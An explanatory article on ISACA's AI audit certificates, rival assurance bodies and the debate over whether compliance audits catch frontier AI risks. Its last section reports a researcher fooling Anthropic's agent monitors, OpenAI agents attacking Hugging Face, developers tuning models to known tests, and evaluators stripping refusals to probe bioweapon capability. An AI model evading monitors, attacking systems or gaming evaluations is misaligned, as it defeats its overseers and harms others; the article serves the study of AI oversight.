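# ISACA, AI assurance and the dispute over who should audit AI

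## ISACA and its certificates for auditing AI

ISACA is an international professional association for people who audit, secure and govern information technology. It awards the main certificate for IT auditors, the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), and since May 2025 it has sold further certificates to people who audit AI, secure it or manage its risks. It is one of several bodies that want a part in the fairly new job of checking whether an AI system, and the organisation behind it, deserve trust. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should do this job and what it should involve. Some think the methods auditors already use on payroll software and customer databases will mostly work for AI. Others think those methods miss the most serious risks, at least in the companies that build the most capable models.

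### Audit, assurance and certification

In an audit, an auditor examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications and requires a member of staff to review every refusal. An auditor would take a sample of refusals, look for the record of each review and report how many records were missing. Auditors call the required review a control, meaning a measure that limits a risk.

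AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, and the organisation behind it, deserve trust. An audit is one way to do that. Another would be to feed the loan system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode and count how often the answers differ. A compliance-style audit checks whether the required policies, controls and records exist and whether staff follow them. It doesn't examine what the AI system can do, so the bank could have a perfect file of staff reviews and still run a system that turns down the wrong people.

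The bank's own audit function can do this work as an internal audit if it is independent of the lending department, or an outside body can do it as a third-party audit.

The word "certified" causes some confusion because people, organisations and certifiers can all hold formal approval. ISACA's AI certificates are all credentials, which belong to people who have met a professional body's requirements, usually including an exam. Management system certification belongs to an organisation, and is a certifier's statement that its policies and processes meet a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Accreditation belongs to a certifier or tester that a body such as UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has formally recognised as competent and impartial. So an accredited firm could certify a bank's management system, and the bank could employ a dozen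 auditors with credentials, without anyone having certified its loan system.

### From data processing to AI

ISACA began as the EDP Auditors Association, named for "electronic data processing", an old term for business computing. According to ISACA's published timeline, it had 1,500 members in 1976, and its first full-time employee worked from a spare bedroom. It introduced CISA in 1978. It introduced COBIT, a framework for governing an organisation's IT, in 1996 and took its present name in a 2008 rebranding, according to an ISACA article on its 55th anniversary. It reached 200,000 members in November 2026, in more than 190 countries, according to India Education Diary's *ISACA Reaches 200,000 Members Advancing Digital Trust and AI Governance* (2026).

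CISA is for people who audit, control, monitor and assess an organisation's IT and business systems. ISACA's *The Career Elevating Impact of CISA* reports that more than 200,000 people have earned the certificate since it began. That total includes people who have since retired or let it lapse.

### The Advanced in AI Audit certificate

ISACA launched the Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) on 19 May 2025 for people who already hold an audit or accounting qualification. At launch, candidates needed ISACA's own CISA, the Institute of Internal Auditors' Certified Internal Auditor (CIA) certificate, or the American Certified Public Accountant (CPA) qualification. ISACA later added six accounting credentials: two from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, two from Australia, and one each from Canada and Japan. TechIntelPro's *ISACA Expands Eligibility for Advanced in AI Audit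 (AAIA) Certification* (2025) dates that change to 24 July.

The list has since grown again. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* also names accountancy bodies in England and Wales, Hong Kong, Nigeria, and Australia and New Zealand. Every CISA holder qualifies, but the accountants and internal auditors must also work in IT audit or IT advice. The wider list suggests that ISACA thinks the job requires audit training first and AI knowledge second.

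The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one best answer. ISACA gives candidates two and a half hours, or 100 seconds a question, at a test centre or under remote supervision. Members pay $459 and everyone else $599, and a successful candidate pays another $50 to apply for the certificate. The questions fall into three domains, which ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* weights as follows:

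- AI governance and risk (33%): types of AI model, AI policies and programmes, risk management, privacy and data governance, and the relevant ethics, regulations and standards.
- AI operations (46%): data management, development methods, change management, supervision of a system's outputs and decisions, testing techniques, threats specific to AI, and incident response.
- AI auditing tools and techniques (21%): audit planning, sampling, collecting evidence, data analytics and reporting, including the use of AI to do the auditor's own work faster.

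The outline also has 23 tasks, 21 of which begin with the word "evaluate". In one, the auditor evaluates whether the organisation has settled who owns AI-related risks, controls and decisions. At the bank, that would mean finding the manager responsible for a wrong refusal. In another, the auditor evaluates the design and effectiveness of controls specific to AI, which would include the sample of staff reviews. A third task concerns whether the data that goes into a model is appropriate, and whether it introduces bias or breaches privacy. An auditor might ask whether the bank trained its system on decades of loan decisions by prejudiced managers.

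Most of the rest concern the organisation around the model. Nine of the 23 tasks deal with management programmes, such as those for vendors, access rights or incidents.

The syllabus covers testing techniques, but candidates only answer multiple-choice questions about them and never test a model. None of the tasks requires the auditor to measure what a model can do or try to break its safeguards. Applicants also do not have to submit an AI audit they have carried out. In a May 2025 brochure, ISACA described the credential as one for people with "some technical experience with AI systems", but its current list of steps to certification does not mention such experience. The brochure also says that passing demonstrates the ability to audit AI-driven systems, including large language models. The exam supports the narrower claim that the holder is a qualified auditor who knows which questions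 to ask about an AI system and which documents to request.

To keep the AAIA, holders must complete at least ten hours of AI-related training a year and 30 over three years, and pay an annual fee of $20 for members or $35 for others, according to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* They must also keep the underlying qualification active. ISACA checks the training records of a random sample of holders each year and revokes the certificates of those who do not comply. From 2027, all 30 hours must match the AAIA exam outline, under ISACA's *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026). CISA requires 120 hours over three years, at least 90 of which must match its own outline.

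Ten hours a year is not much in a field where a syllabus can go out of date within months, and ISACA seems to know this. Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current*, reports that the association is updating its certificates and training faster. It has also proposed bylaw changes, including a lower quorum for member votes, which its board chair defends as a way to respond to members more quickly.

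### Certificates for security, risk and governance

AAIA was the first of four planned certificates, each for a profession that ISACA already serves. ISACA launched Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) on 19 August 2025. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* explains that AAISM is for people who already hold an established security certificate, either ISACA's own CISM or the CISSP.

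ISACA followed with Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), in an announcement dated 15 April 2026 (Training Industry, 2026). Candidates need experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 qualifying certificates. ISACA tests them on fitting AI into an organisation's existing risk governance, managing risk across the life of an AI system, and running an AI risk programme.

At the bank, a security manager with AAISM would protect the loan system against attackers. A risk manager with AAIR would work out what could go wrong with it, how much that would cost, and what to tell the board. An auditor with AAIA, ideally independent of both managers, would then check whether the protections work.

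The fourth certificate is Advanced in AI Governance, which ISACA (2026) lists as AAIG and marks as a beta, or trial version. In the beta for the risk certificate, ISACA offered approved volunteers a discount and collected their comments before settling the final version. Maundrill (2026) reports in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* that ISACA plans to launch the governance certificate in early 2027. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described it to reporters in Munich as an umbrella over the work of security, audit and risk staff. He also said that uptake of the AI training had been positive, especially in Europe, the US and Asia, though this is hard to assess without a count of certificate holders.

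In February 2026 ISACA issued the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework, a free document it had last updated in 2020. The framework sets standards for auditors' roles, ethics, conduct and skills, defines the profession's terms, and gives guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting audits. The new edition includes guidance on auditing AI and machine learning and brings AI governance within the scope of IT audit. It treats AI as one more technology for IT auditors to cover, alongside cloud computing and business automation. It also raises ISACA's expectations of auditors on transparency and the oversight of automated systems. A companion guideline on sampling, or choosing which records to examine and how many, now takes account of audits that rely on data analysis.

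### The case that audit skills carry over

ISACA says it built AAIA for professionals who already have a strong grasp of the audit process. It argues that auditors know how to gather evidence, test controls and stay independent of the people whose work they examine. In its view, these skills take years to acquire and do not depend on the technology, so it is quicker to teach an auditor about AI than to teach an AI engineer to audit.

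"The tools to manage AI risk already exist," Dimitriadis told Sims in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*. He meant risk management, preventive controls, detection, incident response and recovery, which are all routine in cyber security. But organisations lack people with the skill to apply them to AI, he said.

The kind of organisation that most auditors work for strengthens the argument considerably. A hospital, a retailer or a council is far more likely to use AI than to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its problems are often ones that IT auditors have already met with other software: nobody knows which departments have bought which tools, the contract with the vendor is vague about data, or a system keeps running after the person in charge of it has left.

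The main reason for caution comes from ISACA itself, which concedes in its article making the case for AAIA that deep learning models lack transparent logic and that AI is "not widely understood by IT auditors". It adds that people who audit AI need to know about the underlying models, data science, statistics and mathematics. The exam outline covers types of model and data analytics, but neither statistics nor mathematics has its own heading. An auditor without statistics could still find the missing staff reviews at the bank, but would struggle to judge whether the bank's test for bias used enough cases or compared the right groups. The auditor would have to take the word of the people who ran the test, which is a problem for someone whose value lies in independence. The UK government also has doubts about existing certificates. The gap between what auditors know and what they need to know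 is wider at frontier developers, where the most serious risks come from what the models can do.

### The AI Pulse Poll

ISACA's evidence that organisations need such people comes mainly from its own annual survey. For the 2026 AI Pulse Poll, it asked more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cyber security, privacy and emerging technology how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In the results ISACA (2026) released in March, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reported that 59% of the 681 European respondents did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

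The full results came out in May. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, but only 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year before. A quarter had no active policy, and 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system.

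These figures measure what respondents know or believe, not how long a shutdown takes. A privacy officer who answers "don't know" may have an engineering colleague who could switch the system off in a minute. ISACA also sells the training and certificates that would close the gap, and it used both announcements to advertise them. That does not make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to treat them as a rough sign of unpreparedness rather than a measurement.

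Even so, the shutdown question suits ISACA's case fairly well, because an auditor does not need to understand neural networks to ask for the shutdown procedure, find out when staff last practised it, and time them carrying it out. Neither announcement gives figures on whether people with the new certificates do this more often or better than other auditors.

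## How internal auditors, the IAPP, ISO certifiers and UK bodies divide the work

ISACA's certificates cover only the person who does the audit. If the bank hired an auditor with an AAIA, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) would still set the professional standards for that auditor's department. The employee who wrote the bank's AI policy might hold a certificate from the IAPP, an association that began in data privacy. An outside certifier could approve how the bank manages AI, and a British consortium is working out what people who do such work should know. Each of these bodies approves something different, and they rely on very different evidence.

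### The Institute of Internal Auditors

Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, but they normally report to its board rather than to the managers they examine. The IIA's main guidance to them on AI is its Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework. The IIA (2024) updated it in September 2024 with more on generative AI and large language models. The document opens with a history of AI and advice on finding out how an organisation uses it. The framework itself covers governance, management and internal audit, followed by a checklist and glossary.

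The framework draws on the IIA's Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk. At the bank, the lending managers who run the loan system are the first line. The risk and compliance staff who set and monitor limits are the second, and the internal auditors who check the work of both are the third. Auditors can use the framework to assess the bank's AI strategy, look for risks and evaluate controls over data, algorithms and cyber security. They aim for "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for high confidence that falls short of certainty. An auditor could conclude that the bank's reviews of refusals work well without promising that every refusal was right.

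In August 2026 IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced four recently added questionnaires, available only to members through the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*. One helps a board's audit committee judge whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately. Another helps risk managers assess how well management handles AI risks. Auditors use the other two to examine the board's oversight and management's controls. Questionnaires are an easy way to start, but they record what people believe about their own work, so the auditor still has to compare the answers with the records.

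All of this is voluntary, but the IIA also issues mandatory Topical Requirements, which set a minimum for audits of particular risks. If an auditor's risk assessment leads to an assurance audit on one of these topics, the auditor must consider every requirement and document a reason for each one left out, according to the IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?* Outside reviewers check that documentation when they assess the audit department's quality. The requirements are only recommended for advisory work.

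The IIA's first Topical Requirement, on cyber security, took effect on 5 February 2026. IIA Switzerland's *Topical Requirements* (2026) lists three more: third parties (15 September 2026), organisational behaviour (15 December 2026) and organisational resilience (30 April 2027). In March, Seeuws's *IPPF Update* (2026) listed planned consultations on corruption, talent management and fraud. The IIA has neither issued nor announced a requirement on AI. It consults the public for 45 days on each requirement and then gives auditors 12 months' notice, so a binding requirement on AI would be more than a year away even if consultation began now.

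The omission is deliberate. In *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard*, Seeuws and Stroebel Powers (2025), two of the IIA's standards staff, explain that the IIA reserves mandatory requirements for mature areas with well-established practices, and that there is not yet agreement on how organisations should govern and control AI. This is a sensible reason not to bind auditors to requirements that might be wrong. It is in some tension with ISACA's view that the tools for managing AI risk already exist. Both could be right if the general tools are well established but people disagree about which of them work on AI.

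An auditor at the bank would still be subject to the existing requirements. The requirement on third parties could apply if the bank bought its loan system from a vendor, and the one on cyber security if attackers might tamper with the system.

The IIA has no direct rival to the AAIA. Its main credential is the Certified Internal Auditor (CIA), which has a three-part exam. None of the three global certifications Seeuws listed is specific to AI. The IIA does run courses on auditing AI, and its *AI Enabled Internal Audit Certificate Program* teaches auditors to use AI tools such as ChatGPT in their own work. ISACA accepts the CIA as a route to the AAIA, and the IIA lets CISA holders earn the CIA through a single shorter exam.

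### The IAPP's certificate for AI governance

The IAPP, formerly the International Association of Privacy Professionals, offers the AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) for people who run an organisation's AI governance. These people write the policies, keep a list of the AI systems in use, decide which ones need a closer look, and follow changes in the law.

Version 2.1 of the IAPP's body of knowledge, its outline of what candidates should know, has four domains. The first covers the foundations of AI governance, including what AI is and why it needs governing. The second covers the laws, standards and frameworks that apply to AI. The other two cover how to govern a system's development and how to govern its deployment and use. At the bank, an AIGP holder might have written the rule that a staff member must review every refusal.

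The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions and no prerequisites, so a recent law graduate who has never worked with an AI system can take it. The certificate is therefore evidence of knowledge, not experience. ISACA, by contrast, reserves the AAIA for qualified auditors and accountants. The difference makes sense because governance staff come from law, privacy, engineering and other fields, and no single prior qualification would suit them all.

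Holding the AIGP does not show that someone can choose a sample, test a control or write up a finding. An AIGP holder may also be the wrong person to do the audit, since someone who wrote the bank's policy on refusals cannot judge it independently. Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that the AIGP may provide some of the skills AI auditors need, as may training in cyber security, data science, internal audit and software engineering.

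### Certifying a company against ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants something to show its customers can have a certifier check its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The system consists of policies, roles and routines, not software.

The company first decides on a scope, which for the bank might be only its lending division or every AI system it uses. The company then assesses the risks and likely effects of the systems in scope, chooses controls, and records which of the standard's reference controls it has left out and why. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results before the certifier will issue a certificate.

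The certifier's auditors then read the bank's policies and risk assessments to decide whether it is ready for the main audit. In that second stage, often on site, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the bank does what its documents describe. The bank has to correct any serious failure they find before it can get a certificate. Certificates normally last three years. The certifier does a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller one before renewal.

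So a certificate depends on far more evidence about the organisation than an exam could supply, but it provides rather little information about the loan system itself. The auditors would check that the bank tests for bias and acts on the results, but they would not normally run the tests themselves. BSI, the UK's national standards body, sells such testing as a separate service. It examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets, and uses another standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias.

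Scope matters when an AI developer advertises a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American certifier, had certified its AI management system. That certificate covers how Anthropic manages its work, not whether any version of its model Claude is safe. Two months earlier, Amazon Web Services had announced a certificate from the same firm that covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. A customer who read only the headline might have assumed that the certificate covered all of Amazon's AI.

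ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, explains in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* that auditors need technical knowledge of AI as well as skills in auditing, ethics, law and the client's industry. The standard also covers independence, confidentiality and the certification process. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS can use it to decide which certifiers are competent.

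BSI (2025) presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It pointed out that hundreds of UK firms offer AI assurance, and that many of those services come from AI developers, whose independence is doubtful. The concern seems fair, but BSI stands to gain if customers avoid less formal competitors, because it publishes the British editions of both standards and has certified companies, including KPMG Australia, against the first.

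Certifiers also depend on fees from the companies they assess. General certification rules limit this conflict of interest by barring a certifier from advising a client on the management system it certifies. An accreditor can withdraw recognition from a certifier that ignores these rules. In September 2025, however, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

### The UK's plan for a profession

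The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) came out that same month. Ministers wanted to expand a market that, by their estimate, employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. They forecast £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI, which is far from certain. Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, has spoken of sixfold growth, while the government's figures imply eighteenfold. The number of firms is also uncertain, since the roadmap's foreword gives a figure of more than 524 companies and its introduction lists 161 UK-based ones.

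The government was less sure that customers were getting good work. It considered three ways to raise quality:

- Professionalisation would certify or register the individuals who assure AI systems.
- Process certification would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a bias audit.
- Accreditation would recognise firms that are competent to provide assurance.

The government chose professionalisation for the near term, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for the other options. Process certification can be slow and expensive. The government noted that approval under one well-known international cyber security scheme took six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the cost. A quality mark might also imply that experts agree on the best method when they do not, and it could discourage firms from changing their method once they had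 the mark. Accreditation needs standards for assessors to work from, and few existed for AI assurance.

The IIA held back its mandatory requirements for much the same reason. But professionalisation does not entirely avoid the problem, because whoever writes an exam or a skills framework must also decide what good practice is. The government partly conceded this when it said that a regulated professional body might be premature. It suggested starting with auditors, whose methods are more mature than those in the rest of AI assurance.

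The government found it hard to judge the quality of existing credentials, and observed that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. ISACA, the IIA and the IAPP all have their headquarters in the United States, where they would ordinarily go to an American accreditor. The lack of UKAS accreditation means only that the UK's own accreditor had not checked these certificates, and is not evidence of their quality either way.

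According to the work with the Turing Institute, technical assessors need deep knowledge of complex AI systems, while governance auditors rely more on leadership and strategy, so one certificate may not suit both. Assurance firms were training their auditors in-house because the available courses were expensive or of little practical use, and newcomers had no clear route into the field.

To build that route, the government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, under the leadership of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. BCS has divided the work into five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

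- Skills and competencies: a framework of what practitioners should know, which takes account of existing ones in cyber security, data science and internal audit.
- Ethics and registration: a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering the people who follow it.
- Information access: a statement of what an assurer needs to see for each type of work.
- Data standards and international interoperability: recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how to fit the UK's approach with those of the EU and US.
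- Building the profession: a vision paper and recommendations on growth and on formal recognition.

Registration could be the most important of these for ISACA. Under the UK government's definition, a registration body assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards. An AAIA holder who had passed the exam but never audited an AI system might therefore not qualify. BCS has not decided how demanding its register will be, and the consortium is still considering whether the profession should rely on registration, certification or both.

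The workstream on information access deals with how much auditors get to see, a problem that credentials can't solve. Depending on the job, an outside auditor may need the bank's training data, the workings of its model or only its documents. Companies often hesitate to share these because they are confidential, or because nobody has told them how much to share. Even a well-qualified auditor who sees only the policy documents can do little more than a compliance-style audit.

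The consortium's core members are BCS, UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute, along with two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. ISACA, the IIA and the IAPP are not core members. They could still be involved as observers or through an industry advisory group led by techUK, since BCS does not name the members of either. The choice of core members favours the institutions that already run British standards and accreditation. Some of them sell certificates or training, so they have a commercial interest in what the new profession requires.

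The consortium had an awkward start. In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had convened it, and moved responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Penketh reported that week in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was waiting to hear which department would oversee the consortium. The consortium's initial term is only one year.

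By late September the consortium was working on the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), which still described a sector with no agreed framework and no professional body. The same month Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, told a conference in Edinburgh that the consortium was helping to lay the foundations of an "emerging profession". Logan also referred to the July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents targeted the AI platform Hugging Face, O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, but a code of ethics for assurers would have done little to prevent it.

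The government's investment in measurement addresses the problem more directly. In the roadmap it promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable systems. In January 2026 it signed a four-year contract with NPL, the UK's national measurement laboratory, to run a Centre for AI Measurement that will develop tests for AI systems and help companies validate their own. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), and the centre must produce at least three research outputs a year. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes the centre as part of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, little will be left for other applicants. The government had planned to take the first applications in spring 2026, but techUK's September agenda still described the fund's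 opening as something to prepare for.

### What each body approves

The table compares the bodies as of late 2026. The last column covers independence from the people or organisations that the body or its certificate holders are supposed to check.

| Body | What it offers | For whom | Evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | AAIA, a credential for auditing AI | Qualified auditors and accountants | An existing qualification and a multiple-choice exam | Depends on the holder's job: an employee or an outside auditor |
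| IIA | CIA credential, mandatory audit standards and voluntary guidance on AI | Internal auditors and their departments | A three-part exam for individuals; outside reviews of departments' work | Auditors are independent of the managers they audit, but not of the organisation |
| IAPP | AIGP, a credential for governing AI | Anyone, chiefly governance staff | A multiple-choice exam with no prerequisites | Holders often run the programme an auditor would check |
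| ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, such as BSI and Schellman | Management system certification | Organisations that develop or use AI | Documents, interviews and sampled records, with yearly checks | Outside bodies, paid by the organisations they certify |
| UKAS | Accreditation | Certifiers and testers | Assessment of competence and impartiality | Separate from the certifiers it assesses |
| BCS-led consortium | No certificate yet; a code, a skills framework and a registration process in preparation | Future AI assurance professionals | Undecided | Some members sell certification or training |

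## The argument that compliance audits miss frontier AI risks

A frontier developer could employ a team of AAIA holders, earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a dangerous model. A compliance-style audit needs criteria written in advance, such as the bank's rule on reviewing refusals. But the gravest risks at a frontier developer come from what its models can do and how they behave, such as whether they can run a cyberattack or deceive the people who supervise them. Nobody measures these things very well, and the results can change with each new model.

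The argument depends mostly on the claim about measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to believe it. Evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and they often don't specify what a model must do to pass. Their tests can miss failures, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. At the bank, by contrast, two auditors who count the missing reviews in the same files should get the same number.

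The critics object to a method of auditing, not to ISACA. Their argument also applies to technical evaluators, because a clean result from a poor test is weak evidence too. Evaluators need better tests, which usually require more access to the model and the company.

### Access, timing and unreleased models

In early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could only send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators cannot try every possible prompt, and a developer that knew the test questions could adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

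With "white-box" access, evaluators can examine the model's internal workings. They can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat its safeguards, or train it a little further to see whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally display. Casper and colleagues also wanted evaluators to see the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests, which would help them decide where to look.

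Access has improved since then, but unevenly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some evaluators can now read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This can help them tell a model that won't do something from one that can't. But companies still gave evaluators inconsistent access, information they often couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks to work. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

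A few months later METR, another non-profit evaluator, got much further. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. The researcher had an advantage because the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes. If they had, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Even so, an auditor who checked only that Anthropic had monitoring software running would have missed the weakness.

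In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the July attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had spent several days on site at OpenAI, and they could not have made this kind of finding by reading the company's policies.

Compliance audits can also miss changes made between visits. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier normally returns once a year, while a developer may change its products every few weeks. Even if the model stays the same, the developer can make it more dangerous by relaxing a filter or giving it a new tool. Brundage and colleagues describe most outside assessments as one-off snapshots and note that companies often update their systems without giving evaluators a chance to test them again.

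Developers also use models they have not released. An auditor could correctly find that the public product is well controlled without examining a more capable internal model that has wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, mistaking a sound judgement about one part of a company for a judgement about the whole. METR similarly considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than tests of a single model at release, at least for the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

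Brundage and colleagues found other weaknesses in outside assessments as of late 2025. Developers sometimes published results without naming the evaluator or explaining the method. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts and relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator who published embarrassing findings might not get to test the next model. Certifiers have a similar conflict of interest, but they at least answer to an accreditor.

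### A worked example: biological weapons

Take the question "Could this model materially help someone build a biological weapon?" Suppose a developer has published a safety framework that explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The framework requires a test of biological capabilities before each release, and stronger safeguards if the model scores above a threshold. The developer's new model scored below the threshold.

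An AAIA holder would ask who was responsible for the test, whether staff ran it before the release, and who approved the result. The auditor might also compare the reported score with the raw results and check that no manager had raised the threshold shortly before the release. If these checks found no problems, the auditor could conclude that the developer had followed its own procedure.

If the certificate's scope included this model, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the developer's risk assessment covered biological misuse and would examine a sample of the records of its controls. The auditor could conclude that the developer had a working system for managing its risks even if the sample included nothing on biological misuse, which might happen because a large developer has many risks to manage.

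A frontier evaluator with enough access would test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, switch off the filters that block dangerous questions, and ask biologists whether the answers would help a novice more than a search engine would. The evaluator might find that the developer had tested the ordinary version, which scored badly because it refused to answer. The evaluator could conclude that the model would materially help anyone who got past its safeguards, and would then try to find out how hard they are to bypass.

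All three could be right. The evaluator's conclusion is the most useful here, but if the tests had found nothing, it would have meant only that one team, in the time it had, could not get dangerous help from the model. The evaluator might also never learn that the developer kept the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any filters. An auditor who examined the developer's security might discover this.

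The developer could now amend its framework to require tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and an AAIA holder could then check that those tests were done. Compliance auditors can therefore check for what evaluators discover once it becomes a written rule, though perhaps too late for the model that prompted the rule.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

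The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's selection rate of 0.4 by the men's 0.5 gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US regulators have a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

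For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for these audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, and the final count for 391 employers was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, an uncertainty they called "null compliance". The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

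Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and kept it private. They also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a strong incentive to hide it, since the fines for not publishing could cost much less than a discrimination lawsuit.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of the audits that employers did publish and found that missing demographic data could conceal ratios below 0.8. In their example, if the tool had also rejected ten women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio would be about 0.73, but the audit would still report 0.8. They also found that some measures did not reflect how employers used the tools.

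The city did little to catch these problems. Its consumer protection department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that its own auditors had found at least 17 potential instances in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

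This is weaker evidence against compliance-style audits than it might seem. The bias audit does measure what a tool does, although narrowly. Employers' freedom to exempt themselves is a fault in the law, not in the audits. The comptroller's staff found the extra problems by reviewing the same published audits more carefully, which is what good compliance auditors do. But the law's record does support the critics' worry that an auditor can produce a correct but misleading number.

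Hiring tools are only partly comparable to frontier models. A hiring tool does one job and leaves a long record of decisions, which auditors can count and judge by a familiar rule of thumb. Frontier models are much harder to measure because they do thousands of jobs and the worst harm they could cause may not have happened yet. Enforcement could be easier for frontier models, because they have only a few developers, who would struggle to argue that a law on frontier AI didn't apply to them.

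Access is a problem in both cases. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, so they and their auditors normally can't see the training data or how the software works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left many questions to auditors or standards bodies, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A law on frontier audits that did the same would leave the hardest questions to negotiations with the developer.

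### What compliance auditors could still find

Some disasters have causes that an ordinary auditor could find without specialist technical knowledge. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and that 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported "undue pressure" from management.

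Similar failures could happen at a frontier developer. Managers might press the safety team to approve a model in time for a launch, or nobody might know who has the authority to stop the launch. A company that couldn't account for all its computing power might be running a model it hadn't told the auditor about. ISACA's case that audit skills carry over is strong here, because tracing approvals, interviewing staff and comparing records would help with all of these problems.

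Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments focused much more on models than on how companies make decisions. They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The critics' argument is therefore a good reason to supplement compliance-style audits, but not to abandon them.

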